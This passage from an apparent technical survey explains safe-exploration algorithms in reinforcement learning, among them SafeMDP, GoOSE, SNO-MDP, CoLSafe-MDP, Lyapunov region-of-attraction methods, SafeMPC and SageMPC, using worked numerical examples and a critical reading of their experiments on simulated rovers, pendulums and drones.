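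If the rover has a destination, it doesn't need to map everything. Turchetta and colleagues also applied GoOSE to finding the lowest-cost safe path between two points. Each uncertified state's priority score is the estimated cost of a route that reaches it through certified states and continues through optimistic ones. They ran 64 such tasks on maps of 16 Martian sites. On average, GoOSE found its first path with 30% of the measurements that SafeMDP needed and 13% of its travel cost. SafeExpOpt-MDP, a 2018 algorithm that plans for reward while it explores, had under 1% of SafeMDP's travel cost. However, it took five times as much computing time per iteration and is not guaranteed to find a path when one exists. For each map, the researchers fitted the kernel to 1,000 noisy measurements at random locations, which on a real mission might come from satellite images.

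### Planning for reward inside the certified set

SafeMDP maps the safe region without pursuing any reward. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, added an unknown reward $f(x)$ for arriving at state $x$. The learner has to maximize

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \rho^k f(x_{t+k})$$

while keeping $g$ at or above $h$ throughout. The discount factor $\rho$ is below 1, so later rewards count less.

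Their algorithm, SNO-MDP (for "safe near-optimal"), works in the same order as StageOpt. It first expands the certified set as SafeMDP does, collecting readings of both safety and reward on the way. It then fixes the set and plans within it, setting the reward of each state to its upper confidence bound $u_t^f$:

$$J(x) = \max_{x'} \bigl[\, u_t^f(x') + \rho\, J(x') \,\bigr],$$

where $x'$ ranges over the certified states one move away from $x$. As in SafeOpt, misplaced optimism costs the learner only some reward, because the plan cannot leave the certified set.

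Expanding the certified set completely can take a long time, during which the learner collects little reward. Under Wachi and Sui's early-stopping rule, ES², the learner checks whether further expansion could still increase its reward. It does this by solving a second planning problem on an optimistic set like GoOSE's, with certified states given their lowest plausible rewards and the others their highest. If the best plan still keeps the learner in the certified set from every certified state, the learner stops expanding.

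For example, let $\rho = 0.9$, and suppose the learner can stay in the only certified state, where the reward is at least 0.8. Staying forever is worth at least $0.8/(1-0.9) = 8$. If no uncertified state has a reward upper bound above 0.7, leaving can only lose reward, and expansion stops. If a neighbouring state has an upper bound of 2, moving there permanently could be worth 20, so the learner must keep expanding.

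ES² would continue even if that neighbour were very unlikely to be safe. A practical variant, P-ES², therefore multiplies the value of each move by the probability that the next state is safe. If that probability is 30% for the neighbour, a visit followed by a return to the certified state is worth $0.3 \times (2 + 0.9 \times 8) = 2.76$. This is less than 8, so the learner stops. P-ES² loses the theoretical guarantee of near-optimal reward, but neither rule affects safety.

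Wachi and Sui tested these rules on a Martian map of 40 by 30 cells with a randomly generated reward. The table gives the reward collected over the whole run, as a share of what a planner with full knowledge of the map would collect.

| Algorithm | Share of reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
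| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

None of the algorithms took an unsafe action. Without early stopping, SNO-MDP collected less reward than the older SafeExpOpt-MDP, so its advantage on this map came from stopping the expansion of the safe region early.

### Replacing the Gaussian process with a local average

Computing time for a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings, so twice as many readings take eight times as long. In September 2026, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, presented CoLSafe-MDP, which keeps SNO-MDP's two phases but estimates safety and reward with the Nadaraya-Watson estimator. For each state, this estimator takes a weighted average of the readings nearby:

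$$\hat g_t(x) = \frac{1}{\kappa_t(x)} \sum_{i=1}^{t} K_\lambda(x, x_i)\, y_i, \qquad \kappa_t(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} K_\lambda(x, x_i).$$

The weight $K_\lambda(x,x_i)$ is at most 1, and it is 0 if $x_i$ is further from $x$ than the bandwidth $\lambda$. In the experiments, every reading within the bandwidth had the same weight, so the estimate was a plain average of those readings.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true value lies no further from the estimate than

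$$L\lambda + \frac{r}{\kappa_t(x)} \sqrt{2\,\bigl(1+\nu_t(x)\bigr) \ln\!\left(\frac{2|D|}{\delta}\sqrt{1+\nu_t(x)}\right)},$$

for safety and reward, at every state and in every round. Here $r$ is the size of the noise, $|D|$ the number of states, and $\nu_t(x)$ the sum of the squared weights. The formula needs a Lipschitz constant $L$ that is valid for both functions, but no RKHS norm bound and no information gain.

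The second term covers the noise and shrinks as readings accumulate. The first term, $L\lambda$, covers the error from averaging over different places. A reading from the edge of the bandwidth belongs to a state whose true value may differ by as much as $L\lambda$ from the value at $x$. If every reading came from one such neighbour on safer ground, the average would settle on the neighbour's value, however many readings there were. The formula always allows for this worst case, even if the learner took every reading at $x$ itself. With the settings from the experiments ($L = 0.08$, $\lambda = 1$, $r = 0.04$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 400 states), the interval extends this far on either side of the estimate:

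| Readings within the bandwidth | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L\lambda$ | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Noise term | 0.253 | 0.090 | 0.043 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Total | 0.333 | 0.170 | 0.123 | 0.100 | 0.086 |

A smaller bandwidth reduces the first term, but fewer readings then count towards each state, so the learner has to visit more places. The permanent term also slows the expansion. A learner that knew $g$ exactly could certify a state one unit away from any state with a value of $h + 0.08$. With these intervals, the estimate has to reach about $h + 0.16$, even after unlimited readings.

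The final policy has a similar limit. The user chooses a target $\bar\beta$ above $L\lambda$, and the first phase ends when no interval in the certified set is wider than $2\bar\beta$. The learned policy's value is then at most $2\bar\beta/(1-\rho)$ below that of the best policy restricted to the safe space, which is equivalent to losing $2\bar\beta$ on every move. With these settings, the guarantee allows a loss of just over 0.16 per move. Murali and colleagues prove safety and show that the first phase ends, but they do not prove an equivalent of SafeMDP's theorem that the certified set eventually contains the whole reachable set.

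The updates are fast because the program starts with a full list of the states it will assess. For each state it stores three running sums: the weighted readings, the weights and the squared weights. A new reading changes these sums only for states within the bandwidth, so an update takes as long after 10,000 readings as after ten. The program still has to recompute the certified set and the plan, which the new estimator does not speed up.

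### How far the comparison goes

Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP using ES². On a randomly generated 20-by-20 grid, neither algorithm violated the threshold, and they found similarly good rewards. CoLSafe-MDP's running time hardly changed between 50 and 300 iterations, while SNO-MDP's rose steeply. CoLSafe-MDP needed more iterations to expand its certified set, but less time.

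The second test used Martian terrain around a crater, with slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe.

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP with ES² |
|---|---|---|
| Certified states, as reported | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward in the second phase | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Violations | 0 | 1 |
| Computing time, first phase | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time, second phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |

The researchers conclude that their algorithm finds nearly three times as many safe states as the baseline, 1,979 against 674. But they describe the map as a 40 by 40 grid with one sixth of its cells unsafe, which leaves only about 1,330 safe cells. Either the grid was larger than described or 1,979 is a count of something other than certified safe cells. If the description and the baseline's 674 are both right, the true ratio can't be much above two.

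The number of certified states is also an unfair measure, because ES² is supposed to stop expanding, though only when there is little more reward to gain within safe reach. Reward is a better measure, but CoLSafe-MDP is far ahead on that too. The stopping rule should have kept that gap small, so its size suggests that the Gaussian process was badly set up for this map. Murali and colleagues write that they couldn't reproduce SNO-MDP's results with the published settings and had to choose others. They raised the parameter that controls the width of the intervals from 2 to 4.1 and halved the length scale for safety from 2 to 1. Both changes tend to make a Gaussian process certify fewer states from the same readings.

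The single violation is weak evidence too, since Wachi and Sui had none with their own settings on a different area of Mars. CoLSafe-MDP's lack of violations depends on its Lipschitz constant, which the researchers carried over from the random grid to the real terrain. The reduction in computing time is the most convincing result, because it follows from how the estimator works and appears in both tests.

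Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm saves this computing time but needs more iterations, because it expands the safe set more cautiously. For a rover, each iteration can mean another drive, which may take far longer than the ten seconds of computing saved. The trade-off makes more sense when measurements are quick, or when there are so many that a Gaussian process becomes too slow.

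### When the same action can lead to different states

All these algorithms assume that an action always has the same result, but a rover may skid on sand. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, February 2026) extends GoOSE to actions that lead to one of several states with known probabilities. A state is now returnable if the learner can act so that it returns to the certified set with probability 1, without ever entering a state that fails the safety test. The number of moves this takes may vary between attempts.

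In the four-state chain, again without the ramp and with state 0 as the seed, suppose that a move from state 1 to state 0 succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the learner in state 1. The learner needs 1.1 attempts on average to get back, so state 1 is returnable. Now suppose that in the other 10% of cases the learner slides over the ledge into state 2. Nothing bad happens to it there, but it can't get back, so state 1 is no longer returnable.

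The program finds such cases by elimination. It first keeps every state from which some action might bring the learner closer to the certified set and cannot take it to a state that fails the safety test. State 1 stays in this round because state 2 passes the safety test. In the next round, the action may lead only to the remaining states, 0 and 1, so the program removes state 1 because the learner could slide from there into state 2. The rounds continue until no more states are removed. Similarly, on the way out, the learner may try to enter a new state only if every state the action could lead to is returnable.

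These conditions depend on which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. The learner can therefore tolerate errors in the probabilities, but it needs a complete list of possible outcomes. A slide that happens once in a million moves rules out state 1 just as one that happens once in ten does. The probability of 1 applies only to the motion. Whether the states on the way back are safe still depends on the confidence bounds for $g$, which hold with high probability at best.

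Shinde and colleagues also describe a version for continuous states, where the result of an action varies around its expected value with Gaussian error. Tracking exact sets of states would take too much computation, so they test individual states instead and drop the return condition. Gaussian error has no upper limit, so few actions could satisfy a condition that requires certainty. The algorithm still aims to keep the robot safe at every moment, but it no longer guarantees that the robot can finish its task, so a rover could drive into the crater and be unable to get out.

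## Growing a region of attraction with a Lyapunov function

For states that vary continuously, such as the angles and speeds of a robot, Shinde and colleagues dropped the requirement that the learner can get back. Control theory offers a way to keep this requirement. For example, a pendulum that a motor balances upright recovers from a small push, but after a hard one the motor is too weak and the pendulum falls. The states from which it recovers make up the region of attraction of its policy, the rule that sets the motor's torque from the current angle and speed. Inside this region, the learner can stop experimenting at any moment and let the policy bring the pendulum back upright.

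The learner doesn't know where the region ends, because that depends on how the real pendulum moves. In the previous section, the learner usually knew the state $T(x,a)$ each action led to and had to find out which states were safe. Here it knows $T$ only roughly, and a state counts as safe if the policy can bring the system back from it.

### One step instead of a whole path

To find out directly whether the system returns from a state, one would have to follow its entire path. A Lyapunov function $v$ reduces this to a check of a single step. It is continuous, zero at the target state (here the origin) and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, the energy is often a good choice. Write $T_\pi(x) = T(x,\pi(x))$ for the next state under policy $\pi$, and $V(c)$ for the level set of all states with $v(x) \le c$. If

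$$v(T_\pi(x)) < v(x) \quad \text{for every } x \ne 0 \text{ in } V(c),$$

then every path that starts in $V(c)$ stays there and converges to the target.

The path stays inside because the next state has a lower $v$ and so lies in the same level set, where the same argument applies. The path converges because $v$ keeps falling but can't go below zero, so it approaches a limit. If that limit were above zero, the path would keep coming close to a state where $v$ doesn't fall, and the level set contains no such state.

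The decrease condition has to hold on a whole level set. Suppose that $v(x) = |x|$ decreases at each step that starts between $-1$ and 3. The system might jump from 2 to $-1.5$. This lowers $v$ from 2 to 1.5 but takes the system outside the interval, where $v$ may rise again. Only the states with $|x| \le 1$ are certain to return.

### The 2016 method for a fixed policy

Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, used this idea to learn the region of attraction of a policy that doesn't change. In continuous time, the condition is that the rate of change of $v$ is negative:

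$$\dot v(x) = \nabla v(x)^{\top}\bigl(m(x) + e(x)\bigr) < 0.$$

Here $m$ is the engineer's model of the system under the policy and $e$ is the model's unknown error. A Gaussian process estimates $e$ from measurements. Since $\dot v$ depends linearly on $e$, the same Gaussian process gives a prediction and a standard deviation for $\dot v$. Low values of $\dot v$ are good, so the confidence bounds swap roles and the upper bound certifies safety.

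In each round, the learner finds the largest level set in which the upper bound on $\dot v$ is below a small negative margin at every grid point. It adds the seed set to this level set, then measures at the most uncertain state in the combined region. For a variant that expands the region using a Lipschitz constant, Berkenkamp and colleagues prove a theorem similar to SafeOpt's. With high probability, the estimated region stays inside the true region of attraction and, after a finite number of measurements, contains everything the learner could certify with accuracy $\varepsilon$.

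They tested the method on a simulated pendulum half a metre long, with a motor too weak to recover from more than 30 degrees. The engineer's model was linear, ignored friction and used a mass of 100 grams instead of the true 150. The region calculated from this model alone was larger than the true one and included states from which the pendulum would fall. The learner started from a seed set of states with angles up to 5 degrees and angular velocities up to 10 degrees per second. After 100 measurements, its estimate lay inside the true region. The estimate was cautious partly because of the margin, which a finer grid would have reduced without new data.

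### Checking a continuous region on a grid

A year later, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, let the learner improve the policy as well. Their version works in discrete time steps and assumes a deterministic system. A Gaussian process predicts the next state as $\mu(x,a)$, and the true next state lies within $b\,\sigma(x,a)$ of the prediction with high probability. If $v$ changes by at most $L_v$ per unit of distance, then at the next state it is at most

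$$u(x,a) = v(\mu(x,a)) + L_v\, b\, \sigma(x,a).$$

A program can't compute this bound at infinitely many states, so it uses a grid fine enough that every state $x$ has a grid point $\bar x$ within distance $\tau$. Moving from $\bar x$ to $x$ changes the policy's action by at most $L_\pi \tau$, where $L_\pi$ is the policy's Lipschitz constant. State and action together change by at most $(L_\pi + 1)\tau$. With $L_T$ as the Lipschitz constant of $T$, the next state therefore changes by at most $L_T(L_\pi+1)\tau$, and $v$ at the next state by at most $L_v$ times that. Meanwhile $v(x)$ itself differs from $v(\bar x)$ by at most $L_v\tau$. Adding these up gives

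$$v(T_\pi(x)) - v(x) \;\le\; v(T_\pi(\bar x)) - v(\bar x) + L_{\Delta v}\,\tau, \qquad L_{\Delta v} = L_v L_T (L_\pi + 1) + L_v.$$

So $v$ falls at every state near $\bar x$ if the grid point passes a stricter test:

$$u(\bar x, \pi(\bar x)) < v(\bar x) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau.$$

The theorem requires this at every grid point in the level set. The grid point nearest to a state near the edge can lie just outside the set, so a careful implementation checks those points too.

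Suppose $v(x) = |x|$ and the model predicts that the policy takes the system from $x$ to $0.8x$. If $L_v$, $L_T$ and $L_\pi$ all equal 1, then $L_{\Delta v} = 3$, and a grid with $\tau = 0.03$ gives a margin of 0.09.

| State | Predicted $v$ at the next state | Uncertainty | Upper bound | Has to be below | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | yes |
| 2, little data | 1.60 | 0.35 | 1.95 | 1.91 | no |
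| 2, more data | 1.60 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 1.91 | yes |
| 0.4, perfect knowledge | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.31 | no |

The new data don't change the prediction at $x = 2$, so the state passes only because the uncertainty has shrunk. The certified region can then extend to $|x| \le 2$ if the grid points in between and on the negative side also pass.

The last row shows a problem that more data can't solve. Close to the target, $v$ can't fall much, and a drop of $0.2|x|$ exceeds 0.09 only if $|x|$ is above 0.45. With an uncertainty of 0.1, the test fails wherever $|x|$ is below 0.95. A grid ten times as fine would lower the 0.45 threshold to 0.045, but the test would still fail at the target, where $v$ is zero.

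Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore start with a policy that already stabilizes the system in a small region around the target. An engineer can often design such a policy from an approximate model, because these models tend to be accurate near the target. This region is the seed set, and the algorithm treats the initial policy's actions there as having passed the test. In the example, the seed set has to cover at least $|x| \le 0.45$. Where $v(x)$ is below the margin, no action could pass the test, so the idealized algorithm must keep the initial policy's actions at those grid points.

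The margin also depends on how sharply the policy's action changes with the state. Raising $L_\pi$ from 1 to 10 raises $L_{\Delta v}$ from 3 to 12, so the grid must be four times as fine in every direction to keep the margin at 0.09.

### Improving the policy and trying new actions

A different policy may have a larger region of attraction. To find one, the learner has to know what other actions do, which means trying some of them. The policy's own actions have to lower $v$, but a single experimental action only has to leave the system somewhere inside the certified level set $V(c_n)$:

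$$u(x,a) \le c_n.$$

Suppose the learner has certified $|x| \le 2$. At $x = 1$ it may try an action that should lead to 1.7 with an uncertainty of 0.2, because the next state would be at most 1.9. The action raises $v$, but the current policy can bring the system back. The learner may not try an action that should lead to 1.9 with the same uncertainty, since the system could end up at 2.1.

The practical algorithm repeats five steps.

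1. Update the policy by gradient descent.
2. Find the largest level set $V(c_n)$ in which every grid point passes the test under the new policy $\pi_n$.
3. Among the state-action pairs in this level set with $u(x,a) \le c_n$, choose the one whose result is most uncertain.
4. Drive the system to that state, take the action and observe the next state. The policy $\pi_n$ serves as the backup policy, which takes over if an action might lead out of the level set, and it brings the system back after the experiment.
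5. Add the measurement to the Gaussian process.

In step 1 the learner minimizes, summed over all grid states,

$$\text{cost}(x,\pi(x)) + \rho\, J\bigl(\mu(x,\pi(x))\bigr) + \lambda\,\bigl[\,u(x,\pi(x)) - v(x) + L_{\Delta v}\tau\,\bigr].$$

$J$ is the predicted discounted cost of all later steps. The bracket is negative where the state passes the test, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This term only encourages a safe policy. Step 2 ensures safety by certifying a level set for whatever policy gradient descent produces. If the new policy's certified region is smaller, the learner can return to the previous policy.

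The learner also needs a Lyapunov function $v$, and Berkenkamp and colleagues used $J$ itself. Without discounting, $J$ falls at each step by the cost of that step, so it is a Lyapunov function if every state except the target has a positive cost. With discounting, $J$ can rise. For example, if $J = 10$, the step costs 0.1 and $\rho = 0.98$, the next state has $J = 9.9/0.98$, or about 10.1. Such states fail the grid test, so a poor choice of $v$ makes the certified region smaller but not unsafe.

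### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem assumes valid Lipschitz constants, a model error with an RKHS norm of at most $B$, and the multiplier

$$b = B + 4r\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)},$$

where $r$ is again the size of the noise and $\gamma_n$ counts one reading per state variable in each measurement. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the certified level set then lies inside the true region of attraction of the current policy in every round, and every permitted experiment leads to a state in that region. For these two results the model doesn't have to be a Gaussian process, as long as its confidence intervals are valid.

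The theorem also bounds the number of measurements after which the learner can safely try every state-action pair in the reachable set for accuracy $\varepsilon$. This set grows in rounds, as in SafeOpt, but each round is more complicated. A hypothetical learner that knows the outcomes of its permitted experiments to within $\varepsilon$ first finds the pairs that lower $v$ by enough. It then picks the policy with the largest level set that uses only those pairs, and finally adds every pair that leads back into this level set. The resulting set therefore depends on $v$ and the class of policies, and a different Lyapunov function could lead to a larger region.

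This exploration guarantee applies only to an idealized algorithm, which chooses from a finite list of actions and expands its sets with Lipschitz constants. It must also solve exactly for the best policy in each round, which Berkenkamp and colleagues call intractable. The practical version uses gradient descent and the Gaussian process's own bounds. It loses the guarantee of complete exploration but keeps the safety guarantee, because a poor policy update can only slow the expansion.

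### The 2017 pendulum experiment

The test again used a simulated pendulum with a weak motor and gave the learner an initial model with too low a mass and no friction. The best policy for this model applied too little torque, so its region of attraction was small. The new policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger and still lay inside the true one. The pendulum never fell during learning, and the final policy brought it upright much better than the initial one.

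For this experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues set $b = 2$ because the theoretical multiplier was too conservative. They acknowledge that the test then holds with high probability for each state separately, not for all states at once. But a level set is safe only if $v$ falls everywhere in it, so the theorem's failure probability $\delta$ doesn't apply to this run. The experiment shows that a learner can train a neural network policy this way without an accident, but the system was simulated and had only two state variables.

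### Learning the shape of the region

In the small example, $v(x) = |x|$ has the same value at 2 and $-2$, so if the system diverges from $-1.5$, the learner can't certify $+1.8$, even if that state is safe. In two dimensions, a quadratic Lyapunov function has ellipses as level sets, and the true region may have a different shape. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, call this a shape mismatch. The mismatch can get much worse with more state variables. For example, the largest ball inside a cube fills 79% of it in two dimensions, 8% in six and 0.03% in twelve.

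To fix this, they learn $v$ as well. They define $v(x) = \phi(x)^{\top}\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ is a neural network that outputs zero only at the target. To ensure this, they make no layer narrower than the one before it and give the weight matrices a special form. This makes $v$ positive everywhere except at the target, whatever the weights, so training only has to make $v$ decrease along the system's paths.

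The training algorithm first certifies the largest level set of $v$ that it can. It then simulates the system forward from states in a slightly larger level set. A state whose path enters the certified set must be in the region of attraction, since the system converges from there. The algorithm reshapes $v$ so that its level set includes these states, then checks the new $v$ on the grid.

On a simulated pendulum, the learned function certified most of the true region of attraction, more than a standard quadratic function did. A polynomial function did poorly because its method can't represent the torque limit. Richards and colleagues do not guarantee that the certified region grows. It can shrink during training if $v$ stops falling somewhere, which tends to happen near the target, where $v$ is almost flat, so they gave extra weight to states there.

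The simulations used the true dynamics, which a learner doesn't have, and a learner on a real robot has to avoid trying out states beyond the certified region. Richards and colleagues suggest simulating with the Gaussian process's prediction instead and using the 2017 method's confidence bounds to determine what is safe. A bad prediction would then lead to a badly shaped $v$ but not to a false certificate. They did not test this combination.

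### Replacing the grid

With 100 values per state variable, a drone with 12 state variables would need a grid of $10^{24}$ points. Newer methods use programs that check a whole box of states at once by calculating an upper bound on the change in $v$ throughout the box. If the bound is negative, $v$ falls everywhere in the box. Otherwise, the program splits the box into smaller ones and checks those, so it uses small boxes only where $v$ barely falls. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) adds a neural network to a quadratic Lyapunov function and verifies the result with a general-purpose solver.

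*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early method of this kind. According to *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025), the method enlarged the region by up to 600% compared with the one guaranteed for a common type of linear controller. But *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) points out that its neural network policy didn't necessarily output the action that holds the system still at the target. When it doesn't, the proof that the system converges there is invalid.

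Li and colleagues build the correct action into the policy. They train the policy and the Lyapunov function together, first on a mix of states from inside and outside the current estimate of the region, and then on states where a search finds that $v$ doesn't fall. To handle the failure near the target without a seed set, they leave a small level set around the target out of the test. They prove that every path from the large level set enters the small one within a finite time and stays there, but not that the system settles at the target itself.

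For a cart balancing a pole, the region was more than 330 times as large as the best earlier result. How much could be proved depended strongly on the number of state variables.

| System | State variables | Strongest evidence | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and other small systems | 2 | Proof that paths reach the small level set | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Cart and pole | 4 | The same | 21 hours |
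| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | Proof that it stays within a level set, and a search that found no counterexample | 58 hours |
| Drone moving in three dimensions | 12 | Over a million simulated paths, all of which converged | none |

Simulated paths are much weaker evidence than a proof. When Li and colleagues left out the second stage of training, every trained cart-and-pole controller passed the simulation test, but none passed formal verification. For the 12-variable drone, a longer search often still found states where $v$ didn't fall.

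All these proofs assume known dynamics, so they don't yet solve the learner's problem. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer by allowing for disturbances up to a limit that depends on the state. A Gaussian process could in principle supply such a limit for the model's error. The method verified its results faster than earlier methods on six simulated systems, but computing time still grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

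Another approach is to learn the dynamics with a neural network and verify that network together with the policy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a problem of this type, in which a network models a drone that moves in a vertical plane. A proof about the network holds for the real drone only if someone can bound the difference between the two. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits Zhou and colleagues with a method that bounds this difference using Lipschitz constants.

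### Getting to the chosen state

The exploration guarantee also assumes that the learner can bring the system to any state in the certified region. SafeMDP had to certify that the learner could both reach a state and return from it. A Lyapunov function guarantees the return from every state in the level set, but not that the learner can reach those states. The policy only moves the system towards the target, so the learner needs other actions to move it outwards. With a weak motor, some combinations of angle and speed may be unreachable.

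If the learner can't reach the state it has chosen, the system is still safe because the backup policy takes over before it can leave the level set. But the learner doesn't get the measurement, and the region may stop growing. In 2016, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggested choosing only from states the system can reach safely, which requires computing those states separately.

A learner can also collect data as it moves instead of aiming for a particular state. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a method with a separate exploration policy that drives the system around the boundary of the safe set. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), a Gaussian process learns the model's error, and a Lyapunov condition defines a set that the system should stay in with high probability. An optimizing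 controller then chooses actions that keep the system safe and make the data more informative.

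## Learning policies for large continuous systems

The Lyapunov methods certify a whole region of states before the learner moves. To act, however, the learner only needs to check that its next moves are safe under every model that is still plausible, and that they end somewhere it can stay safely. Several methods check only this, for one plan or policy at a time, and never compute the whole certified safe set.

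### Planning the way back before setting out

Engineers often run machines by model predictive control. The controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first, observes the new state and plans again. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) adapts this to safe exploration in a method called SafeMPC. Taking action $a$ in state $x$ leads to the state $T(x,a) = m(x,a) + e(x,a)$, where $m$ is an engineer's model and $e$ is its unknown error. A Gaussian process estimates $e$ from data. The learner knows which states and actions are allowed. For a car, the limits might be the edges of the lane and the largest steering angle. The user also supplies a backup policy and a region that the system never leaves under that policy, such as slow driving near the middle of the lane.

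Looking several steps ahead is harder than predicting one step, because after the first action the learner no longer knows exactly where it will be. SafeMPC therefore predicts an ellipsoid that contains every state the system might be in. To get the next ellipsoid, the program moves the current one through a linear approximation of $m$, shifts it by the predicted error, and enlarges it to allow for a deviation in each state variable of up to

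$$b\,\sigma(\bar x,a) + \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\nabla m}\,l^2 + L_e\,l.$$

Here $\bar x$ is the centre of the current ellipsoid and $l$ is the greatest distance from the centre to its edge. The first term covers the uncertainty about $e$ at the centre. The second covers the error of the linear approximation, where $L_{\nabla m}$ bounds how fast the slope of $m$ can change. The third covers how much $e$ can vary across the ellipsoid. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the real system stays inside the chain of ellipsoids at every step.

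These errors build up. Suppose there is one state variable whose uncertainty grows by half at each step, and the model's error adds another 0.1. The learner can slow the growth by planning corrections as well as actions, for example "steer left if the car is further right than predicted". In the second row of the table, the corrections halve the uncertainty from the previous step.

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
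|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty with fixed actions | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.32 |
| Uncertainty with corrections | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The learner accepts a plan only if every ellipsoid lies within the allowed states, every action is within its limits, and the last ellipsoid lies inside the backup policy's region. If that region extends one unit on either side of its centre, a plan with fixed actions can last at most four steps.

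After carrying out the first action, the learner looks for a new plan. If it finds none, it follows the old plan into the backup region and then switches to the backup policy. It therefore always has a way back that it has already checked. Koller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a system that starts in the backup region stays within all the limits at every step.

In tests on a simulated pendulum with a weak motor, SafeMPC started with 25 measurements from inside the backup region and used the usual $b = 2$. With one-step plans, the learner got only just outside the region and soon ran out of new things to learn. Four-step plans gathered the most information. With five steps, the last ellipsoid was at first so large that it fitted inside the backup region for only a few plans. The learner gathered more information when it also made a second plan, purely for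 that purpose, that shared only its first action with the safe plan. The theorem guarantees only safety, not that the learner will ever explore far beyond the backup region.

### Looking for unknown obstacles

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) does guarantee exploration, but for the opposite problem, where the learner knows exactly how the system moves and doesn't know where the obstacles are.

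As in SafeMDP, the learner takes noisy readings of a safety function $g$ and must be able to reach a state and return from it, but along a continuous path. Let $X_n$ be a set of states in which the system can safely remain, such as every certified spot where a car can stand still. A state $z$ is usable if some trajectory of limited duration starts in $X_n$, passes through $z$, ends in $X_n$, and satisfies $\ell_n(x) \ge h$ at every state $x$ along the way. An optimizer searches for a single trajectory to a usable state where the confidence interval is still at least $\varepsilon$ wide, so the program doesn't compute the whole region of usable states. The learner follows the trajectory and takes a reading, then the search repeats. Exploration ends when no such trajectory is left.

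The proof that the learner doesn't stop too early resembles SafeOpt's. Suppose the learner has stopped, and that a path leads out of the usable region and back through states with $u_n(x) - \varepsilon \ge h$. Where this path crosses the edge of the usable region, the lower bound equals $h$, so the interval is at least $\varepsilon$ wide and the learner should not have stopped. The usable region therefore contains every state that the system could reach and return from, within the permitted duration, while keeping $g$ at least $\varepsilon$ above the threshold. The proof works for any sufficiently uncertain state, so the learner can choose one that lies on its way. The proofs for SafeOpt and SafeMDP require the learner to choose the most uncertain candidate, which may be far away.

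The argument assumes that only the safety bound or the system's physical limits can form the edge of the region. Prajapat and colleagues give the counterexample of a pendulum that can rotate in only one direction. Detecting a danger ahead would require moving the pendulum close to the edge of the certified states, and from there it couldn't turn back. Their theorem excludes such systems but covers many cars, wheeled robots and drones, because these can make small corrections in any direction, if necessary by manoeuvring.

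In the practical algorithm, SageMPC, the learner plans its next trajectory from where it took its last measurement, without first returning to $X_n$. It can also head for an optimistic goal, as GoOSE does. Prajapat and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot in ten random environments with four runs in each, and every version of the algorithm explored the whole region without a violation. A simulated car found its way around a large obstacle after 146 measurements. The car could make itself safe by braking on certified ground, so its plans were short, and the longest computation took about a quarter of a second. The tests were favorable because the researchers drew the safety functions from Gaussian processes. They also fixed $b$ at about 1.7, well below what the theorem requires.

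### Safety as a cost budget

SafeMPC and SageMPC search for a new trajectory at every iteration. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) argues that methods like SafeMPC require too much computation to run in real time and don't guarantee near-optimal performance. Reinforcement learning usually trains a policy instead, often a neural network that maps a state or a camera image directly to an action. Such a network runs quickly, but it is difficult to certify every state the system might visit while following it.

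Most work on safe policies therefore uses a different definition of safety. Each step has a cost $c(x,a)$, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a policy counts as safe if its expected total cost stays within a budget $C$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \rho^t\, c(x_t,a_t)\right] \le C.$$

ActSafe uses the same condition over episodes of a fixed length, without the discount factor $\rho$. Safe exploration then means that every policy the learner tries must meet the budget, including those it tries only to learn.

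Limiting the expected discounted cost is a weaker condition than never entering an unsafe state. With a budget of 10, a policy may incur a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 90 in the tenth, since its average is 9. Discounting weakens the condition further for late accidents. If $\rho = 0.9$, a crash with a cost of 100 at step 50 adds only about 0.5 to the total.

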